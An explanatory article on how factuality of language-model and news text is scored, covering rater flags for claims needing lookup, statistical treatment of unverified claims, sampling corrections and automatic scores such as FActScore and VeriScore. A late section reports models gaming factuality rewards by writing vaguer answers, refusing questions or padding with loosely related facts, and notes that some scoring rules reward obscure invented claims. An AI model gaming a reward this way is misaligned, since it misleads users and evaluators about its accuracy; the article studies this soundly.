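For example, the description of Dr. Michael Fanning and his foundation is 16 tokens long. In a paragraph of 100 tokens, a rater who flags it marks 16% of the text. If three of the ten raters flag it and the other seven flag nothing, the span coverage of Needs Google is 4.8%. If the same three raters mark "photovoltaic" as jargon, that adds only 0.3 percentage points to the coverage of Technical Jargon. Longer spans raise coverage more, even though a long job title may be no more doubtful than a short date.

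Dou and colleagues also tried weighting the spans by severity and simply counting them. Counting changed the order of the sources for Redundant, Self-Contradiction and Technical Jargon, but not for Needs Google, where human journalism had the most flags on all three measures.

### Why journalists drew the most flags

Encyclopedic, Commonsense and Incoherent errors were less common in text from models trained on news and from the larger GPT-3, and least common in human text. Needs Google and Technical Jargon were the only two labels that raters used more often on human text than on any model's text.

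Dou and colleagues attribute the flags to news containing so much specific information, such as the date of an event or the post a person holds. In GPT-3's paragraphs, flags were about equally common in all news topics, while jargon was concentrated in business, health, science and technology.

The number of flags a rater gives a paragraph depends roughly on three things:

flags ≈ specific claims × share the rater cannot judge × share of those that the rater flags

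These flag rates measure how much checkable detail a text contains that readers don't already know, not the share of its claims that are false. A court report with twelve true names, dates and sums might draw eight flags, while a vague paragraph with two invented figures would probably draw no more than two.

Raters didn't know who had written a paragraph, so their opinions of journalists and machines should have had little effect on the result. The human articles may have contained more specific claims than the models' text, or more obscure ones, such as a local official's name rather than a president's. The published results don't separate these two explanations.

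Bad writing can also reduce the number of flags, because raters mark its more obvious faults instead. In one sample paragraph by GPT-2 Small, the labels Off-Prompt and Incoherent cover the entire text. Dou and colleagues think the smallest model seldom contradicted itself because it made few comprehensible points that it could later reverse. It probably also made few comprehensible claims that anyone would want to look up. Similarly, the demonstration text on the project's *Scarecrow* page gives eight clock times in seven sentences about the search for a missing person. All eight are checkable, but most readers would notice the repetition first.

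The averages do not hold for every paragraph. Of the paper's four annotated samples, the GPT-3 sample has several Needs Google flags and the human-written sample has only one.

### 483 flags and 14 Encyclopedic errors

Dou and colleagues used a bootstrap to find out how much their results depended on the choice of texts. They drew 50 paragraphs at random from more than 200 that GPT-3 had written with the standard settings, counted the marks from about 500 readings, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the average count for each label and the standard deviation (how much the count varied between draws) as a percentage of that average.

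| Label | Average number of marks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Needs Google | 483 | 9% |
| Off-Prompt | 167 | 14% |
| Grammar and Usage | 126 | 13% |
| Redundant | 115 | 20% |
| Technical Jargon | 101 | 24% |
| Incoherent | 97 | 17% |
| Self-Contradiction | 61 | 20% |
| Commonsense | 39 | 22% |
| Encyclopedic | 14 | 29% |
| Bad Math | 9 | 44% |

The ten averages add up to 1,211, but the published total is 1,268. With either total, nearly four in ten marks were Needs Google flags. There were about 36 of these flags for every Encyclopedic error, and about eight for every factual error of any kind (the last three rows, 61 marks). These are counts of marks, not separate claims, because several raters could mark the same words.

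The number of Needs Google flags also varied least from sample to sample. In a test of this size, a 30% drop in a new model's count would stand out for Needs Google but would be within normal variation for Encyclopedic errors. Researchers therefore need many more texts to compare models by known errors than by flags, even though known errors are closer to what most of them want to measure.

### What if flags counted as errors?

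Dou and colleagues left out both kinds of reader issues when they compared total errors for 14 settings of GPT-3. The settings differed in how randomly the model chose the next word and in whether a penalty discouraged it from reusing words. The best setting, which always chose the highest-scoring word and applied the penalty, produced text with about as few marked errors as the human articles. Without the penalty, the same setting did worse than GPT-2 XL.

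If every mark had counted, half of the settings would have appeared to beat human journalists. Raters made an average of 2.91 marks per reading on human text and 3.03 on GPT-3's text with the standard settings, and seven of the 14 settings averaged fewer marks than human text. (These figures count spans rather than the words they cover, and probably include the minor grammar mistakes that Dou and colleagues leave out of their analyses.)

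Counting flags as errors would penalize reporters for including names and dates. It would also give developers a misleading target, because a model could lower its total by writing more vaguely. Leaving the flags out avoids both problems, but then an official or a price invented by a model counts as an error only if raters recognize the invention.

### How consistently did raters flag claims?

Dou and colleagues compared each rater's marks with those of the other nine, using two measures. Precision is the share of the rater's marks that matched the others', and recall is the share of the others' marks that the rater also made. They also trained a program to find the spans and tested it the same way.

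| Label | Rater's precision | Rater's recall | Program's precision | Program's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs Google | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Technical Jargon | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Bad Math | 0.72 | 0.14 | – | 0 |
| Commonsense | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.22 | 0.03 | – | 0 |

When one rater flagged something, at least one other rater usually did too, but a single rater found only a fifth of what the others flagged. A project with one reader per text would therefore miss most of the claims that other readers would want to look up.

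The precision of 0.78 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because each flag has nine chances to match another rater's. Suppose all ten raters notice the same specific claims, but each flags a random 16% of them. The chance that at least one of the other nine flagged a given claim is 1 − 0.84⁹, or about 0.79. Each rater would then have a precision of about 0.79 and a recall of 0.16, close to the real figures. This calculation assumes that a match with any of the nine counts, and that all the claims are equally likely to be flagged. The result suggests that raters agreed on what a specific claim looks like but much less on which ones needed checking. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, since the raters knew different things.

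The program found nearly everything that raters had flagged, though 41% of its own flags matched none of theirs. It did better on Needs Google than on any other label. A program can predict these flags mainly by recognizing names, dates and figures, without knowing whether a claim is true. The program found none of the Encyclopedic errors, which do require that knowledge. This contrast is further evidence that flags increase with the amount of detail in a text. Dou and colleagues had not tuned the program thoroughly, and a current language model would know far more facts, so the result doesn't show that programs can't find Encyclopedic errors.

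A program that flags almost every claim a person might want to check could be a useful first step before looking the claims up. But it would not show what any particular reader knew, because it was trained on many people's combined flags.

### Were the known errors really errors?

Raters agreed much less about Encyclopedic errors than about flags. Dou and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98 for this label, but the figure is high mainly because raters left nearly all words unmarked. Of the words that at least one rater marked as an Encyclopedic error, only 12% got the same mark from a second rater, compared with 20% for Commonsense and 30% for Bad Math. The paper gives no such figures for Needs Google.

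A mark that only one rater made is hard to interpret. That rater may be the only one of the ten who knows the subject, or the only one who has misremembered it. Others may have suspected the same claim and flagged it as Needs Google. Only looking up the claim can show whether the rater was right, because a majority vote would discard a correct mark as well as a mistaken one.

Some workers also expressed doubt rather than knowledge in their explanations. One marked a Commonsense error with the comment "It doesn't seem logical that a Sicilian restaurant would have Chinese take-out." Another found it "hard to believe" that one person had homeschooled 50,000 people. The homeschooling claim is absurd enough to reject outright, but a Sicilian restaurant could sell Chinese food, and a search might show that this one does.

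Even the researchers' own example has this problem. In a paragraph about a possible Apple car, GPT-3 wrote that the company had poached Burberry's head of product design to lead the integration of software and hardware. Dou and colleagues marked this as a Commonsense error because such a person would lack the technical expertise. That makes the appointment unlikely, but the first kind of claim that the training material lists under Needs Google is whether someone holds a certain job.

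The strongest evidence comes from the researchers' own check of 160 marks, ten chosen at random for each of the eight error labels in text from the best GPT-3 setting and ten for each in human text. They excluded marks on stray links and advertisements picked up when the human articles were copied from the web. After adjusting for how common each label was, they estimated that 48% of the marked errors in GPT-3 text were legitimate, compared with 9% in human text.

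Of every 100 marked errors, about 48 were real for GPT-3 and about nine for the journalists. The two sources had seemed equally good before this check because the marks alone did not show this roughly fivefold difference. Pilot studies had suggested that workers rarely marked acceptable text as faulty, but this did not hold for well-written paragraphs. Workers knew their job was to mark problems, which may have encouraged them to keep looking for faults in sound articles.

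These percentages are rough because ten marks per label is a small sample. If five of ten marks were legitimate, the true share could plausibly be between about 24% and 76%. The percentages also cover mostly language errors. Off-Prompt was the most common error label on human text, and Dou and colleagues suspect workers often misapplied it. The overall estimates therefore don't show what share of the Encyclopedic marks was correct.

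Still, a "known error" is only a claim a rater believed to be false. Researchers who need an accurate count of false claims should check the known errors, or at least a sample of them, as well as the flagged claims. This matters more as models improve, because raters' error marks were least reliable on the best-written text.

### Nobody checked the flagged claims

The researchers left reader issues out of this check. No one looked up the flagged claims for the study, so the share that was false is unknown for both the models and the journalists.

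The share of flagged claims that were false was probably much higher for the models than for human writers. Dou and colleagues note that flagged claims from reputable news outlets "should (hopefully) all be factually correct". GPT-3 had learned from web pages collected between 2016 and 2019, but the articles it had to continue were from January 2020. The researchers chose that month so that the model couldn't copy an article it had already seen. Any new details it gave about that month's events would therefore have been guesses, though it could still have been right about older facts, such as who founded a company.

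GPT-3 would look less accurate if even a modest share of the flagged claims were false. If more than about 13% of the 483 flags were on false claims, those flags would outnumber all 61 marks for known factual errors.

### Has anyone used the label on newer models?

No published study appears to have applied Needs Google to a model newer than GPT-3, although the training material and data are public and Heineman and colleagues offer the scheme as a ready-made template. We therefore do not know how often today's readers would flag text by current models. These models write far more coherently than GPT-2 did, so readers are less likely to overlook their specific claims among more obvious faults.

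*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) adapted Scarecrow to the explanations that language models give when they score short stories. The researchers chose five labels after reviewing 20 explanations, and three workers then rated each of 100 others. None of these labels is a needs-verification flag. The closest, "Unsubstantiated Claims", is for explanations that don't refer to the story to support their reasoning. Raters have little need to search, because they can check an explanation against the story.

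Later work on factual text has mostly used labels that depend on a source, such as the "Not checkable" label of Kasner and colleagues. The closest recent work on news is *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), in which language models, not people, judged the individual claims. The models left a large share of the claims undecided. With Google search results, they left fewer undecided but gave more wrong verdicts as well as more right ones. GPT-4 usually gave a verdict even when the search found nothing.

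## How does the treatment of flagged claims change a factuality score?

By the end of a reading, a rater has sorted a text's claims into three groups. Let:

- K be the number of known errors
- U be the number of flagged claims
- S be the number of passed claims
- n be the total, K + U + S

These letters count claims, so the highlighted words about Dr. Fanning and his foundation, which contain two claims, add two to U.

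Known errors lower a factuality score and passed claims raise it. Researchers have to decide how to count flagged claims, and there are three simple rules for doing so.

| Rule | Score | What it assumes about flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flags ignored | 1 − K/n | All are true |
| Flags counted as errors | 1 − (K + U)/n | All are false |
| Flags left out | 1 − K/(n − U) | They are false as often as the claims the rater judged |

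A researcher who ignores a flag keeps the claim in the total, where it counts as true, while one who leaves flagged claims out removes them from the total. Dou and colleagues in effect ignored flags when they compared total errors without reader issues, because the flagged words still counted toward the length of the paragraph. Thomson and Reiter instead counted their not-checkable statements as errors.

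### A ranking that depends on the rule

Suppose raters judge 100 claims from each of two models. Model A mostly repeats well-known facts, while model B gives more names, dates and figures that the raters can't confirm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors (K) | 6 | 3 |
| Flagged claims (U) | 10 | 40 |
| Passed claims (S) | 84 | 57 |
| Score with flags ignored | 94% | 97% |
| Score with flags counted as errors | 84% | 57% |
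| Score with flags left out | 93.3% | 95.0% |

With the same marks from the raters, B is 3 points ahead if the researchers ignore flags and 27 points behind if they count them as errors.

Which model is more accurate depends on how many of the flagged claims are false. Suppose someone looks up A's ten flagged claims and finds that two are false, which brings A's total to eight false claims. B already has three known errors, so it has fewer false claims than A only if fewer than five of its 40 flagged claims, or less than 12.5%, are false. B's flagged claims would have to be considerably more reliable than A's, of which 20% were false.

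Leaving flagged claims out of the score also relies on a guess, which is that they are false as often as the claims the raters judged. The raters judged 60 of B's claims and found 5% of them false, so the score of 95.0% is correct only if 5% of the flagged claims, or two of the 40, are also false.

### What can researchers conclude without looking anything up?

Flagged claims pose a problem that economists and survey statisticians have studied as missing data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes an example from 1989 in which researchers want to know how many homeless people have a home six months later, but can find only some of them. The share with a home among the people they can't find could be anything from 0 to 1.

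The calculation splits the overall share into two parts:

share true = (share true among judged claims × share judged) + (share true among flagged claims × share flagged)

If the raters' other judgments are all correct, the share of B's claims that are true is 0.95 × 0.6 + t × 0.4, where t is the unknown share of flagged claims that are true. If t is 0, this is 57%, the score B gets when flags count as errors. If t is 1, it is 97%, the score B gets when researchers ignore the flags. The true share must lie between these two scores, which always differ by the share of claims that raters flagged.

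Looking up flagged claims narrows this range. Checking 20 of the original 40 would reduce its width from 40 points to 20, whatever the results. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't narrow it. If the raters read 10,000 of B's claims and again flagged 40%, the range would still be 57% to 97%.

A's range, 84% to 94%, lies entirely inside B's, so these data can't show which model is more accurate. One model is certain to be more accurate only if its known errors and flagged claims together are fewer than the other model's known errors. That will rarely happen when raters flag far more claims than they reject.

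Many statisticians have found such ranges too wide to be useful. Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that William Cochran helped propose a cautious approach of this kind for surveys in 1954, then played it down in 1977 because the ranges were too wide. Researchers more often assume that data are "missing at random", meaning that whether a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself. Leaving flagged claims out of the score relies on this assumption.

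Manski considers the assumption rarely credible outside ideal experiments, and it is hard to defend for flagged claims because whether raters flag a claim depends on the claim itself. A language model may be more likely to invent an obscure job title than a famous one, so its flagged claims may be false more often than those the raters could judge. The flagged claims in a good newspaper may nearly all be true.

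Researchers can also make a weaker assumption and report a narrower range. If they believe that between 5% and 25% of each model's flagged claims are false, A's accuracy is between 91.5% and 93.5%, and B's is between 87% and 95%. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Here, the two ranges overlap, so even this assumption doesn't settle which model is better.

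### When error marks and passes are wrong

The range is reliable only if every known error is really false and every passed claim is really true. Raters make both kinds of mistake, and a more general formula allows for them:

error rate = (aK + qU + mS) / n

where:

- a is the share of known errors that are really false
- q is the share of flagged claims that are false
- m is the share of passed claims that are false

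The three simple rules all set a to 1 and m to 0. They differ only in q, which is 0 when researchers ignore flags, 1 when they count flagged claims as errors, and K/(K + S) when they leave flagged claims out.

Suppose that for B, a is 0.9, q is 0.1 and m is 0.02. Then 2.7 of its marked claims, 4 of its flagged claims and 1.14 of its passed claims are false, for a total of 7.84 out of 100. The error rate is 7.8% and the accuracy is 92.2%, which differs from the score under each of the three rules.

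With other values, the true accuracy can fall outside the range. If 10% of B's passed claims and all its flagged claims were false, its accuracy would be 51.3%, below the supposed minimum of 57%. If only half of its known errors were real errors and all its other claims were true, its accuracy would be 98.5%, above the supposed maximum of 97%.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured a and m for a program that checks claims. One language model answered 160 questions about heart disease, and a cheaper model compared each claim in the answers with passages from medical guidelines. The researchers then reviewed all 606 rejections, some of which were repeats of the same claim.

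| What the review found | Rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supported the claim | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

The value of a was therefore only about 0.47. To estimate m, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the program's verdicts and found five errors. That doesn't mean that 5% of accepted claims were wrong, because the sample included extra doubtful ones. A second program had disputed 11 claims in a set of 300, and the doctor reviewed all 11 but only 89 of the other 289. Three of the 11 and two of the 89 were wrong. Weighting each group by its true size gives

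m = (289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) ≈ 3.2%

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

This rate is low, but the program had accepted 14,274 claims. Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 452 of them were wrong, though it could be anywhere from 95 to 963. The program may therefore have accepted more errors than the 284 it caught. It had guidelines to consult, and people who work from memory could have quite different rates. Still, passed claims are usually the largest group, so even a small m can have a large effect on the score.

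Researchers can't reuse a value of a from an earlier study, even if the raters are equally skilled, because a also depends on the share of claims that are false. Suppose raters mark half of all false claims and mistakenly mark 1% of true ones. In a text with 100 false claims out of 1,000, they make 50 correct marks and 9 mistaken ones, so a is 85%. In a text with 10 false claims out of 1,000, they make 5 correct marks and about 10 mistaken ones, so a is about a third. This could help explain why, in the Scarecrow study, a much smaller share of error marks was legitimate on journalists' text than on GPT-3's.

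*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two rates that should depend less on the quality of the text: how often a judge accepts correct answers and how often it rejects incorrect ones. The researchers estimate both from a sample that people have also judged. But the method is for judges that give one of two verdicts, so a researcher would first have to decide how to count flagged claims.

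### Estimating the score from a sample

Looking up every claim would give the true score but defeat the purpose of the first reading. Researchers can instead look up a random sample from each group.

Suppose B's test has 10,000 claims in the same proportions as before, with 300 known errors, 4,000 flags and 5,700 passes. Someone checks 50 randomly chosen flagged claims and finds that five are false. The estimate of q is 10%, and its standard error, which measures how much such estimates typically vary between samples, is

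√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.042

or 4.2 percentage points. Flagged claims make up 40% of the total, so they add 0.4 × 4.2 = 1.7 points of uncertainty to B's score. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the 50 checks have reduced the uncertainty about flagged claims from a range of 40 points to one of about 7.

Researchers also need to sample the other two groups:

| Group | Checked | False | Standard error of that rate | Uncertainty added to B's score |
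|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 50 | 5 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Passed claims | 50 | 1 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Known errors | 50 | 45 | 4.2 points | 0.1 points |

The resulting estimate of B's accuracy is 92.2%, with a combined standard error of 2.0 points. (Independent standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.)

If all 50 passed claims had turned out to be true, m could still be above zero. If nearly 6% of passed claims were false, a sample of 50 would contain no false ones about one time in 20. An error rate that high could lower B's score by more than 3 points.

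Checking 50 claims from each group is also inefficient, since known errors add little to the uncertainty. A standard rule in survey sampling is to check more claims from groups that are larger or more evenly split between true and false claims. Given the rates above, the best split of 150 checks is about 86 flags, 57 passes and 7 known errors, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Researchers who ignored the raters' labels when drawing their sample would need about 250 checks for the same precision.

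Researchers don't know the rates in advance, so they can check a few claims from each group and use the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks among the groups. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) deals with such designs. The early results influence which claims researchers select later, so the usual formulas for uncertainty, which assume independent selections, may not apply.

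This approach is much older than language models. Statisticians call it two-phase or double sampling. They measure many items with a cheap, fallible method and a smaller sample with an exact one. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) describes Tenenbein's version from the early 1970s. The paper is about how to count American farms when a survey mistakes some farms for other land and some other land for farms.

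Choosing the claims that seem most doubtful for look-ups can make the estimated error rate too high. If someone picked B's 50 most suspicious flags and found 15 false ones, q would appear to be 30%, and B's estimated error rate would be 15.8% instead of 7.8%. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this verification bias and credit Begg and Greenes with showing in 1983 that an analysis has to correct for it. Researchers can still check suspicious claims more often, as Masimov and colleagues did, if they know each claim's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

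When researchers only need to know whether a model meets a set standard, such as 95% accuracy, they can stop checking as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ham and colleagues developed a procedure that also decides whether an AI judge, a person or both should assess each item. In their simulations, it cost up to 39% less than using only AI judges or only people, whichever was cheaper. They assume that a person's verdict is always correct, which is optimistic for factual claims.

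### Correcting a score with prediction-powered inference

A related method starts with a score based on the raters' labels and uses a random sample of checked claims to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for combining many machine predictions with a small amount of reliable data. For factuality ratings, the formula is

corrected score = score from the labels + average of (truth − label) in the checked sample

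where "truth" is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and "label" is 1 or 0 depending on whether the scoring rule counts the claim as true.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, notes that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. The formula is unbiased however poor the labels are, so researchers can start with either way of counting flags. The next table shows the estimate for B, using the same error rates as before and a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 claims.

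| Starting point | Score from the labels | Average correction | Corrected score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ignored | 97.0% | −4.8 points | 92.2% | 1.6 points |
| Flags counted as errors | 57.0% | +35.2 points | 92.2% | 3.5 points |
| Checked sample only | – | – | 92.2% | 1.9 points |

Ignoring flags and counting them as errors are two starting points that lead to the same corrected score on average, but ignoring them gives a more precise result because nine in ten flagged claims are true in this example. Counting flags as errors is worse than not using the labels, because the correction has to reverse so many wrong labels. If most flagged claims were false, counting them as errors would be the better starting point.

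*PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss of precision by weighting the labels by a number, λ. When λ is 1, the labels have their full effect, and when it is 0, the estimate uses only the checked sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ and, with a suitable λ, at least as precise as an estimate from the checked sample alone. For B with flags counted as errors, the best λ is about 0.14, which reduces the standard error from 3.5 points to 1.8.

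A researcher might also train a program on checked claims to predict which flags are false. If the researcher then uses the same claims to correct the program's predictions, the errors will look smaller than they are, because the program was trained on those claims. Riaño (2026), in *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample*, warns that even splitting the sample into training and correction parts adds uncertainty, because a different split would have produced a different program.

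Researchers who compare models need a separate correction for each. Mozer shows that if two groups share a correction, it cancels out when their scores are subtracted, leaving any difference in how wrong their labels were. Suppose A has the same values of a, q and m as B. Its real accuracy is 91.9%, so with flags ignored its score needs a correction of −2.1 points, compared with −4.8 for B. A shared correction of about −3.5 would put A at 90.5% and B at 93.5%. B would seem to lead by 3 points when its real lead is 0.2. Checking more claims would not reduce this bias.

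### What does each rule reward?

Developers choose between models, and sometimes train them, on the basis of such scores. A scoring rule can therefore influence how models write.

If B's developer removed all 40 flagged claims from its text, 60 claims would remain, three of them known errors, and the score would be 95.0% under all three rules. Under the rule that counts flags as errors, that is a rise of 38 points, even though 36 of the 40 deleted claims may have been true. The easiest way for a developer to raise that score is therefore to make the text vaguer.

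Ignoring flags has the opposite effect. If B added ten invented job titles that raters couldn't check, its score would rise from 97.0% to 97.3%, because the total number of claims would grow while the number of known errors stayed the same. Any invented claim would raise the score this way if it were plausible enough for raters to flag or accept it.

If the score excludes flagged claims, B's ten inventions don't affect it. This rule also rewards a model for making its false claims harder to recognize. If B replaced one of its known errors with an obscure false claim, its score would rise from 95.0% to 96.6%.

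Experiments support the concern about vague text. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with a reward that treated unverified claims as errors. For long answers, the main part of the reward was 1 if reference material supported every claim and 0 otherwise.

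With such a reward, each extra claim adds a risk of losing it. If every claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims earns the reward 77% of the time and one with 14 claims only 49% of the time. Wang and colleagues also subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little detail, but in this example that penalty would be too small to make the longer answer worthwhile.

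The table shows results for the chosen version of the training. The last column is the number of claims per answer multiplied by the share of claims that have support.

| Model | Task | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | Questions about a document | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B | Biographies | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B | Other long factual answers | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
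| Qwen3-4B | Questions about a document | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Biographies | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Other long factual answers | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

The share of supported claims rose in all six cases, but in five of them the answers contained fewer supported claims than before. In the sixth, Qwen3-4B's biographies, the answers contained more supported claims and far fewer unsupported ones. Some of the supported claims missing from the other five may have been padding.

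After training, Qwen3-4B declined to answer about 30% of the biography questions. The share of its biographies with no unsupported claims rose from 5% to 44%, but the researchers counted a refusal as a success because it contained no claims. Refusals could therefore account for most of the rise.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depends on the details of the training. The study used a small model that Meta released in 2024 and an automatic checker that searched the web for support. In one experiment, the model wrote ten answers to each question and learned from the one with the highest share of supported claims. This raised the share from 45.0% to 55.9% on average but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

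In another experiment, they used the share of supported claims directly as a reward. The share rose to 69.7% and the number of supported claims rose to 30.0. The number may have risen partly because they added 1 to the total number of claims to avoid dividing by zero. An answer whose only claim is correct then earns 1/2, while an answer with 50 claims, all correct, earns 50/51.

Chen and colleagues concluded that this model used a different shortcut, adding some facts that had little to do with the question. Another language model, acting as a judge, preferred its answers to those from before training only 43.5% of the time. In early experiments, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for answers that the judge preferred raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with almost as many supported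 claims (29.0) and nearly the same accuracy (68.1%).

There is less evidence about ignoring unverified claims during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 if a program finds no contradiction between an answer and the documents it retrieves, and 0 otherwise. A claim that the documents don't mention doesn't lower the reward, so the model could invent the name of a minor official and keep its reward. Inventing details is still risky, because a single contradiction reduces the reward for the whole answer to 0. The training also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior.

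To test whether models learn to exploit such a reward, researchers could train copies of one model under each rule, then look up a random sample of the claims that the documents neither supported nor contradicted.

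## Do automatic factuality scores keep unverified claims apart from false ones?

Most automatic factuality scores do not separate unverified claims from false ones. A program can search for evidence on every claim in a text, so it has less need than a human rater to flag claims for checking later. But the search is often inconclusive, and the best-known automatic scores then count the claim as an error, just as they would if the evidence contradicted it. Some scoring schemes from 2026 count it as true instead.

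### Split, search, judge, count

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe the procedure that these scores share:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims.
2. A program looks for evidence on each claim, usually in Wikipedia or with a Google search.
3. A language model compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict.

Researchers then count the verdicts, often to find the share of claims that have support.

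For an obscure claim, such as the one about Dr. Michael Fanning, the search may find nothing whether the claim is true or invented. The program's verdict in that case determines whether the score keeps unverified claims apart from false ones.

### One label for contradiction and silence

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a factuality score for biographies, with English Wikipedia as the evidence. The researchers asked three systems, all now obsolete, to write biographies of 183 people. A program listed the claims in each biography, freelancers corrected the list, and other freelancers marked each claim "Supported", "Not-supported" or "Irrelevant". The researchers also built a program that estimates the same score without human help.

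"Not-supported" covers claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. To see what the label contained in practice, Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims by PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine:

- In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. The system had made a baseball player the league's Pitcher of the Year, for example, when he was Pitcher of the Week.
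- In 7 cases, Wikipedia was usually just silent. The system wrote that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentions the other.
- In 5 cases, the claim was subjective.
- The other 5 included three mistakes by the freelancers, one irrelevant claim and one inconsistency within Wikipedia.

The researchers classed the seven silent cases as "page-level contradictions", reasoning that Wikipedia would have mentioned such facts if they were true. That assumption is fair for a major film role but much weaker for another of their examples, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charities. One of the freelancers' mistakes shows the danger of checking only one page. They rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia supports the claim, but on the newspaper's page and not on Arbore's.

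ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Min and colleagues link this drop to how rarely such people appear in the text that models learn from. Wikipedia may also have less information about them, and a true claim that is missing from a short article lowers the score as much as an invented one. Both kinds of claim get the same label, so the score can't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

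"Irrelevant" claims also lower the scores. The instructions describe them as claims to remove from the biography without checking, but the published percentages show that they were still counted in the total.

| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Published score | Score without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
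| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

Refusals to answer make up the rest of each row. Removing the irrelevant claims would not change the order, but it would widen PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to 21.

SAFE, a 2024 successor to FActScore, searches Google instead of relying on Wikipedia, rewrites claims so that they make sense on their own, and drops those it classifies as irrelevant. But it has no verdict for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such two-way decisions as a limitation of earlier methods.

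Two-way verdicts work especially poorly on text that mixes facts with other material. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" as claims to check. No search will support either claim, so a model can lose points for a joke or a personal anecdote.

### VeriScore leaves out some unverifiable claims and penalizes others

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only claims about a specific event or state, and to ignore advice, fiction and opinion. In made-up stories it found 0.03 such claims per sentence, compared with 2.08 in biographies. Three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

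The filter doesn't help with a claim that looks checkable but turns out not to be. To find out how common these are, three annotators judged 320 claims against as many as ten Google results each:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55.0% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42.2% |

In seven of the inconclusive cases, some results supported a part of the claim and others contradicted that same part. In the rest, the claim had at least one part that the results neither supported nor contradicted. One inconclusive claim was that a journal had published a systematic review in 2019 about nicotine and sex differences. The annotators couldn't match the claim to a particular review because it didn't identify one.

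The researchers merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" label because contradictions were so rare. Of the 144 claims that would count as errors under this rule, the evidence contradicted only nine, or 6%.

VeriScore therefore treats unverifiable claims in two ways. It never extracts an anecdote about someone's grandfather, so the anecdote doesn't affect the share of supported claims. It does extract a vague statement about a journal article, but then finds too little evidence for it, which lowers that share.

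The merger is easier to defend if most inconclusive claims are false. The small number of contradictions doesn't rule that out, because a search often finds nothing that contradicts a claim about an invented official or award. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* suggests that many of the claims VeriScore rejects have support. Two of its authors independently labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and they agreed on 203. For those 203 claims, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

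In the other 35% of rejections, both annotators found support in the evidence but the program did not. The 65% can include claims marked "Cannot tell from evidence", so it is not a share of false claims.

These rates can make a large difference to a score. In the same study, a small model that Meta released in 2024 had support for 35% of the claims in its biographies, according to VeriScore. If the audit's rates applied to all those claims, the real share would be

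0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 57%

This is only an illustration. The audited sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and of relevant and irrelevant ones, so its rates may not hold for ordinary text. The annotators also agreed on only 78% of the claims they both labeled.

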